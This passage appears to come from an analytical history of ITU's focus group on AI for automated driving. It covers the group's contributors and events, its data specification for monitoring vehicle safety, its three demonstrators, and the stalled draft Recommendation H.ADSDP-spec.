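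Some of the links with other bodies came through individuals. ITU's *Biographies* (2020) for the September 2020 workshop includes William Gouse of SAE International, who was also co-secretary of VMAD. GRVA's vice-chair invited ITU to join VMAD that same month. John McDermid of the University of York, whose biography ITU published for the London workshop, chaired BSI's advisory board on standards for connected and autonomous vehicles.

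### More than 350 participants, eleven named contributors

Almost anyone in the world could join the group. Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, reports "350+ participants" between January 2020 and September 2022. He does not define "participant", and the figure could include people who registered for a single meeting, so it is weak evidence of how many did regular work.

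The group had to keep a list of participants and report it to SG16, but ITU did not put the list on the group's homepage. Few people are recorded elsewhere as attending a particular meeting. One is Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich. His institute, the IEAI, reported in *Shaping the future of automated driving* that he attended the inaugural meeting. He also spoke at the workshop the day before.

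Authorship is better documented. ITU credits six people with the report on ethics and law:

- Bryn Balcombe (ADA Innovation Lab)
- Gail Gottehrer (a lawyer with her own practice)
- Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl (Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, Germany)
- Nick Reed (Reed Mobility)
- Nynke Vellinga (University of Groningen)

ITU credits five others for the demonstrators report: Kuipers, James Long of TRL, and Niels de Boer, Teng Sung Shiuan and Ana Isabel Garcia Guerra of CETRAN, a Singaporean centre for testing autonomous vehicles. The specification names only Balcombe, as its editor. That makes eleven people, or about 3% of Balcombe's total. Both lists follow a general acknowledgement of "numerous authors", so others may have supplied text or comments without being named.

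Of the eight signatories to the ITU proposal, only ADA Innovation Lab has a named contributor in the reports. The other seven, including Huawei and China Telecommunications Corporation, may have attended meetings.

Speakers at the paired events came from a wider range of organisations than the contributors did. The table compares the two groups, using published speaker details for January 2020, September 2020, October 2021 and May 2022. It includes only some of the speakers.

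| Kind of organisation | Contributors to the reports | Speakers at paired events |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | None | None |
| Regulators and governments | None | RDW, European Commission, Tunisian transport ministry |
| International organisations | None | UNECE, World Health Organization, UNICEF, World Bank |
| Telecom companies | None | Nokia |
| Universities | Groningen, Ingolstadt | Munich, Southampton, Warwick, Braunschweig |
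| Research and test centres | CETRAN, TRL | CETRAN, TRL, Fraunhofer IESE |
| Other firms | ADA Innovation Lab, Reed Mobility, robotTUNER, Gottehrer's law office | Mobileye, Arm, Amazon Web Services, IVEX |

Speaking at a workshop did not, in practice, make someone a member of the group. Only Balcombe and De Boer appear as both speakers and contributors. TRL has the most extensive record after ADA, with speakers at three of the four events and one contributor.

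The absence of carmakers matters most, because they would have had to build whatever the group specified and hand over the data. They may have listened in, or spoken at an event whose speakers are not on record. The closest documented link is Edward Straub, who appears in the September 2020 biographies and ran the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an association of manufacturers and technology companies. Regulators were somewhat closer to the work. Singapore's Land Transport Authority had asked CETRAN to develop standards and rules for trials on public roads, and it helped fund research in the demonstrators report. However, no authority that approves vehicles is among the named contributors. A small circle of academics, test centres and specialist firms could probably agree on a text more easily than carmakers and regulators would have, but it was in a weaker position to get that text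 adopted.

### The link with AI for Good

The group remained linked to AI for Good after the 2019 summit. Its second meeting fell on the planned opening days of the 2020 summit. This may have been deliberate, since ITU later paired the group's meetings with AI for Good events, but no public statement confirms this. In September 2020, ITU included the group's three-hour workshop in the AI for Good programme (ITU, 2020).

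ITU organised the webinar of 2 March 2021 with the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which the British government had asked to review the law on automated driving. The webinar was to cover the commissions' final consultation paper, including how responsibility should shift between ordinary drivers, fleet operators, the company answerable for a driving system and the "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is not driving but may have to take over. The organisers also planned to test the proposed framework against the Molly Problem. RoadSafe's *A Regulatory Framework for Automated Driving* (2021) advertised the event to people working in road safety. ITU's announcement does not name the speakers.

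The subject on 2 June was the European Commission's recent proposal for a legal framework on AI and what it might mean for the car industry. Standards bodies were also to report on their work on safety metrics. AI for Good's *AI Policy, Standard and Metrics for Automated Driving Safety* does not name the speakers.

The 6 October webinar, which launched a wider UN initiative on AI and road safety, is much better documented. ITU's *AI for Road Safety* (2021) lists 25 people for a three-hour programme. ITU secretary-general Houlin Zhao opened it with UN special envoy for road safety Jean Todt, Olga Algayerova of UNECE and Tunisian transport minister Moez Chakchouk. Balcombe then moderated 18 more speakers in two and a half hours, or about eight minutes each.

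Few of their topics concerned AI as a driver. Sveta Milusheva of the World Bank was to discuss how crowdsourcing and private companies' data could fill gaps in road safety statistics, and two speakers from TRL were to present a case study on crash data in India. Caitlin Dolkart of Flare was to speak about countries without emergency phone numbers. Erez Dagan of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, came closest to the group's mandate with a talk on vehicle technology and on gathering map and safety data from fleets. The event brought the group a more senior audience than its technical work had, but its subject was much broader.

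The workshop of 16 May 2022 returned to in-service monitoring. According to AI for Good's *In service monitoring and reporting for automated driving safety* (2022), its speakers included Maria Cristina Galassi of the European Commission, Espedito Rusciano of RDW and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick. The organisers separated the question of how safe a vehicle must be to get a licence from the question of how safe it must remain on the road, and the workshop dealt with the second.

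It also took up an idea from the March 2021 webinar, a "no-blame" safety culture in which companies report failures so that everyone can learn from them. The organisers also asked what evidence a regulator would need to issue fines or withdraw a licence. These aims can conflict, since a company that expects to lose its licence because of its own data has good reason to report as little as possible.

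## How long the group lasted, what it delivered and what became of it

The terms of reference gave the group two years from its first meeting, with the option of an extension. Without one, its work would have ended in January 2022, when it had approved only one of its three reports, but it continued until 29 September. Only SG16 could extend the group, and it presumably did, because ITU dates the mandate from 17 October 2019 to that day. ITU's *Report on Collaboration on ITS Communication Standards and ITS-related activities* (2022), a summary of work on vehicle communications written for TSAG that December, does not mention the extension.

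The same summary lists the group's tenth meeting, on 23 June 2022, so the closing meeting of 28–29 September was its eleventh. The group approved its two remaining reports at that meeting. On 29 September it sent SG16 the final liaison statement listing the approved reports, less than three weeks before SG16's next meeting opened.

### The data specification

ITU published the specification as FGAI4AD-01. It defines a format for a car to report its position, its movement and the other road users its software has detected. The group built it largely from existing parts. The data fields come from ETSI's standard formats for messages between cars and roadside equipment, and the data travels over Zenoh, an open-source communication system that works across wired, Wi-Fi and mobile networks.

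The process has six steps:

1. The car records the time, in milliseconds counted from the start of 2004, along with its position and identification number.
2. It adds its own heading, speed, acceleration, rate of turn and size.
3. It lists the road users its software has detected, with the time of each measurement, their coordinates and the software's confidence in those coordinates.
4. It publishes this data through Zenoh. A separate safety monitor subscribes to whatever it needs, and can run on the same computer, on another computer in the car or on a remote server.
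5. The monitor checks the data against safety thresholds, such as minimum distances.
6. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the monitor can publish an alert and trigger a recording. The format also allows continuous recording.

Optional fields add context, including the type of road, the rainfall, the car's lights and whether a pedestrian is on a zebra crossing.

The specification works out only one test for a near miss, a "safe distance indicator". It compares the sideways, lengthways and vertical distances to another road user with a minimum for each. The indicator becomes false, meaning unsafe, only if all three distances are below their minimums at the same time, with at least 90% confidence.

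Suppose the minimum distances are 1.5 metres sideways, 10 metres lengthways and 3 metres vertically. A cyclist level with the car and 1 metre to its side is closer than all three minimums, so the monitor registers an unsafe distance. It doesn't register one for a cyclist 30 metres ahead, who is beyond the lengthways minimum, or for a cyclist on a bridge 5 metres overhead, who is beyond the vertical minimum.

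The specification supplies no minimum distances, and a useful minimum lengthways distance would have to increase with speed. The confidence rule is a bigger problem because the indicator stays at "safe" if the software has only 80% confidence that a cyclist is too close. A car that detects objects poorly in fog could therefore register fewer near misses than one that detects them well, although it is probably more dangerous.

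Sending the software's conclusions instead of raw camera or radar data saves bandwidth and storage, but it creates another weakness. If the software never detected Molly, the child in the group's crash scenario, the car's record would not include her and the monitor could not find the near miss. Compatibility with ETSI's messages partly solves this, because another car or a roadside sensor could report her in the same format, but only where such equipment exists.

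Even when the software detects Molly, it may record little about her. For each detected road user, the format requires only a time and two coordinates; speed and type are optional. A car could meet the format without recording that it had recognised Molly as human, although most respondents to the group's survey expected the car to recall this. The pedestrian categories are ordinary pedestrian, road worker and first responder. None is specific to children, but a separate optional code covers children on the roadway.

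The listed fields also don't include the software's planned path. An investigator could reconstruct what the car did and much of what it had detected, but would have to infer what it had been about to do. That limits how well investigators can use the data to distinguish a bad decision from bad execution, which is one of ITU's stated purposes for the monitoring.

### Ethics, law and three test sites

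The group first planned FGAI4AD-02 as a report on the public safety benefits of monitoring. It became a report on what ITU called the "ethical and legal considerations of continual monitoring", and set out the arguments about liability, privacy and the road traffic conventions that the mandate raised. The change made sense for a group that wanted access to companies' data, since the legal objections would come first. As a result, none of the three reports was devoted to how many deaths or injuries monitoring might prevent.

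FGAI4AD-03, which ITU published on the same day as the specification, describes demonstrators in the Netherlands, Singapore and London. In its introduction, the group argues that evaluating an automated vehicle takes more than labelled driving data. Evaluators also need accurate simulators, real vehicles to check the simulations against, and benchmarks that can change so developers do not tune their software to a fixed test.

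In the Netherlands, COLUMBUSS planned driverless buses, including a small one with interchangeable modules for passengers and goods. Its pilot sites ranged from rural to urban, and the organisers would raise the level of autonomy at each only after a positive safety evaluation. They also proposed certifying vehicle and driver together, which are currently certified separately.

Its monitoring method, the Safety State Framework, forecasts where other road users might go and calculates the risk of a collision. In one example, the automated vehicle stops overtaking a cyclist because cars could still enter the junction from the left, which puts the forecast risk above the permitted maximum. In another, a vehicle uses a "digital twin", a computer model that runs in step with the real vehicle, and slows for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The demand to be "able to avoid collisions" would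 require this sort of anticipation. A further trial ran the digital twin with a Renault Twizy at under 7 km/h, not much faster than walking pace.

The report's summary calls the framework "promising", compares it to the assessment of novice human drivers and predicts that making it a standard would speed up the commercial use of automated vehicles. The report's editor, Jorrit Kuipers, had an interest in that conclusion because he worked for robotTUNER and Green Dino, and the framework was already part of Green Dino's simulator for training bus and truck drivers.

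**Singapore.** CETRAN's demonstrator was closest to the specification, because it calculated risk from the list of objects that a vehicle's own perception system produces. The researchers fitted a Mitsubishi i-MiEV electric car with sensors and built what they called a driving risk evaluator. It first classifies the car's interaction with each nearby road user, for example as following, driving in parallel or being on a collision course. Each class has its own measure of danger:

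| Interaction | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|
| Passing something stationary or to the side | Sideways clearance |
| Driving in parallel | Sideways clearance, with separate thresholds |
| Following | Clearance relative to the car's speed, or alternatively a minimum time to collision |
| Collision course | The difference between the times at which the two would reach the collision point |

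The evaluator then combines the individual risks into a total, weighting the less pressing ones according to the car's speed and the number of road users nearby. The researchers also drew on a model of how likely a collision is to kill someone, given the speed, the type of road user and the direction of impact.

The researchers applied the evaluator to simulated scenarios, a drive on CETRAN's test track and a drive on public roads in Jurong West. For each, they calculated the total risk over time and the share of time spent in each risk zone. The output shows which interaction caused the danger, so it would be more useful to an investigator than a single score for the trip. But the two drives can only show that the method runs on real sensor data. Showing that a high score predicts crashes would require far more driving, along with actual collisions or a reliable substitute for them.

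London's Smart Mobility Living Lab used public roads in Greenwich and the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. In a 2020 trial, it combined detections from roadside monitoring equipment and an instrumented vehicle, so of the three it best addresses the problem of a car that fails to detect someone. The researchers also mapped rules from the British Highway Code to parts of the road network, built a digital model of the routes, and ran an emergency-braking scenario with a pedestrian in simulation and in reality. At one junction, they found where speeding vehicles were fastest. Finally, they listed the data fields they would ideally have for measuring risk.

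The sites used different methods, and the report compares them only briefly. Its discussion and conclusions both start on page 81, after 78 pages on the demonstrators. One table checks COLUMBUSS against the Molly survey, but the list of tables shows no equivalent for Singapore or London. The three sites therefore demonstrate three ways of monitoring behaviour more than they test a common protocol.

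### Mandate and output compared

The table compares five of the group's tasks with its reports.

| Task | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a minimum performance threshold | Not found | ITU puts thresholds outside the scope of the specification, and ITU leaves them to "individual entities" in the demonstrators report |
| Define the burden of proof | Partly done | The report on ethics and law discusses who must prove what after a crash |
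| Define "careless" and similar words | Not found in the two reports of September 2022 | The specification's only definition of its own is "assisted driving", and the demonstrators report's is "shadow driving" |
| Find gaps in standards and law | Partly done | The report on ethics and law identifies the gap left by Article 34bis, but none of the three reports is a general gap analysis |
| Specify the data an evaluation needs | Done | The specification lists a minimum set of data and optional additions |

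In "shadow driving", a human drives while an AI, without the driver's knowledge, makes its own decisions about the same traffic. This would be an easy way to compare the two, but it does not help decide what counts as careless driving.

The group had therefore deliberately moved from asking how well AI must drive to asking what a car must report about its driving. In the demonstrators report, it said it wanted future standards to be "policy agnostic", so that manufacturers certifying themselves, insurers, independent safety organisations and government regulators could all use them. It also wanted them to work with any software architecture, both in simulation and on the road, at a reasonable cost.

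There is a good case for this order of work. Nobody can enforce a threshold without data, and countries that disagree about acceptable risk could still compare results recorded in one format. But the universal threshold was the mandate's main aim. Without one, CETRAN had to choose its own clearances for the Singapore demonstrator before its evaluator could classify any manoeuvre as risky, and two regulators could reach opposite conclusions from the same data about whether a car drove safely.

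### The draft Recommendation

SG16 acted quickly on the specification. Balcombe's case for turning it into a standard, ITU's *Draft A.1 justification for the new work item H.ADSDP-spec* (2022), is dated 17 October, the first day of the study group's meeting. By the end of the meeting, SG16 had agreed to start the work and had an initial text, ITU's *H.ADSDP-spec* (2022). The specification was the only one of the three from which SG16 started a draft Recommendation at that meeting. SG16 had received the report on ethics and law earlier, through ITU's *LS on approved Technical Report FGAI4AD-02* (2022), dated 29 July, almost eight months after the focus group approved the report.

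ITU registered the draft as H.ADSDP-spec on 28 November 2022. Its entry gives December 2023 as the target date and lists two supporters: the Telematics Industry Application Alliance, which had signed the founding proposal, and the British government's digital and culture department. The department's support was a small advance on 2019, when no government had signed. Study Group 17, which handles security, replied about the new work in February 2023 in ITU's *LS/o/r on the initiation of new work items* (2023).

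The draft missed its target of December 2023, which ITU's entry still showed in June 2024. A later version of the entry gave the target as 2025 and listed the draft under Study Group 21 (SG21), which had taken over SG16's work. That version still named Balcombe as editor and gave the status as "under study".

SG21 moved drafts towards approval in March and July 2026, but H.ADSDP-spec was not among them. In ITU-T's usual procedure for technical standards, a group "consents" to a draft when it considers the text ready for members' final comments and approval. SG21's working parties consented to twelve new drafts in March (ITU, 2026), and the full study group consented to 46 in July (ITU, 2026). The July list included other texts on vehicles, covering automated parking, voice assistants and the detection of distracted drivers. SG21 also discontinued eight pieces of work in July, but H.ADSDP-spec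 was not one of them.

That leaves the draft's status in December 2026 uncertain. ITU's secretariat prepared a list of "stale" work for SG21's October 2025 meeting (ITU, 2025). Only members can read the list, but a draft almost two years past its first target would have been an obvious candidate. SG21 may have dropped the draft then, or it may have approved it, but dormancy or discontinuation seems more likely given the earlier delays. The relevant working party next meets on 17 December 2026. H.ADSDP-spec is not among the six drafts listed for consent on its agenda, though others that are ready can be added. SG21 next meets in full in April 2027.

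According to ITU's *Vehicular multimedia communications, systems, networks, and applications*, the SG21 team responsible for vehicles still has the task of studying the focus group's reports "towards their endorsement as ITU-T Recommendations". It also has a task on evaluating the performance of AI that drives. These tasks allow the work to continue but set no deadline.

Another SG16 focus group, on vehicular multimedia such as in-car entertainment, did better. SG16 set it up in July 2018, and it also finished in September 2022, with three reports. By then two of them had become Recommendations, F.749.3 and H.551, and SG16 started a draft from the third that October. Honda, Changan, Great Wall and Dongfeng all held leadership posts in that group, whereas no carmaker is among the named contributors to FG-AI4AD. The comparison is imperfect because the multimedia group started over a year earlier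 and entertainment systems raise fewer questions of liability. Still, SG16 could turn a focus group's reports into standards, and industry involvement probably helped.

### UNECE and the AI for Road Safety initiative

The group's other intended audience was UNECE. ITU submitted the report on ethics and law to GRVA's session of 23–27 May 2022, two months before it formally sent the report to SG16. In January 2023 an ITU expert presented the group's results and the other two reports to GRVA. The session report, reproduced by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes the specification as a proposal with a "nomenclature of data" for monitoring automated driving systems in use. That description is accurate, and more modest than the group's original aim. The session report shows that GRVA heard about the protocol but doesn't show that GRVA adopted it.

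UNECE meanwhile developed its own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 was due to hear a progress report in 2025 on GRVA's drafting of a new regulation on automated driving systems. The papers for the same session included guidance on data storage in automated vehicles. The new rules include in-service monitoring. A plan for 2026 and beyond, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists monitoring and reporting, data storage and safety cases among existing items needing amendment or improvement. A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe.

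Monitoring became part of vehicle regulation, as FG-AI4AD had wanted, but this is not evidence of the group's influence. The Dutch vehicle authority had called for continuous monitoring before the group existed, and GRVA's own working groups were dealing with validation by 2020. A provision that used the group's data format or cited its reports would be much better evidence. If the unfinished items include what data manufacturers must report, the protocol could still be useful, although UNECE could write its own format.

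The AI for Road Safety initiative was launched at the group's webinar in October 2021, with a programme mostly about uses of AI other than driving. It shared the group's goal of reducing road deaths but did not depend on agreement about a driving threshold. ITU's December 2022 summary for TSAG listed only the three workstreams and the three reports as the group's main achievements, leaving out the initiative.
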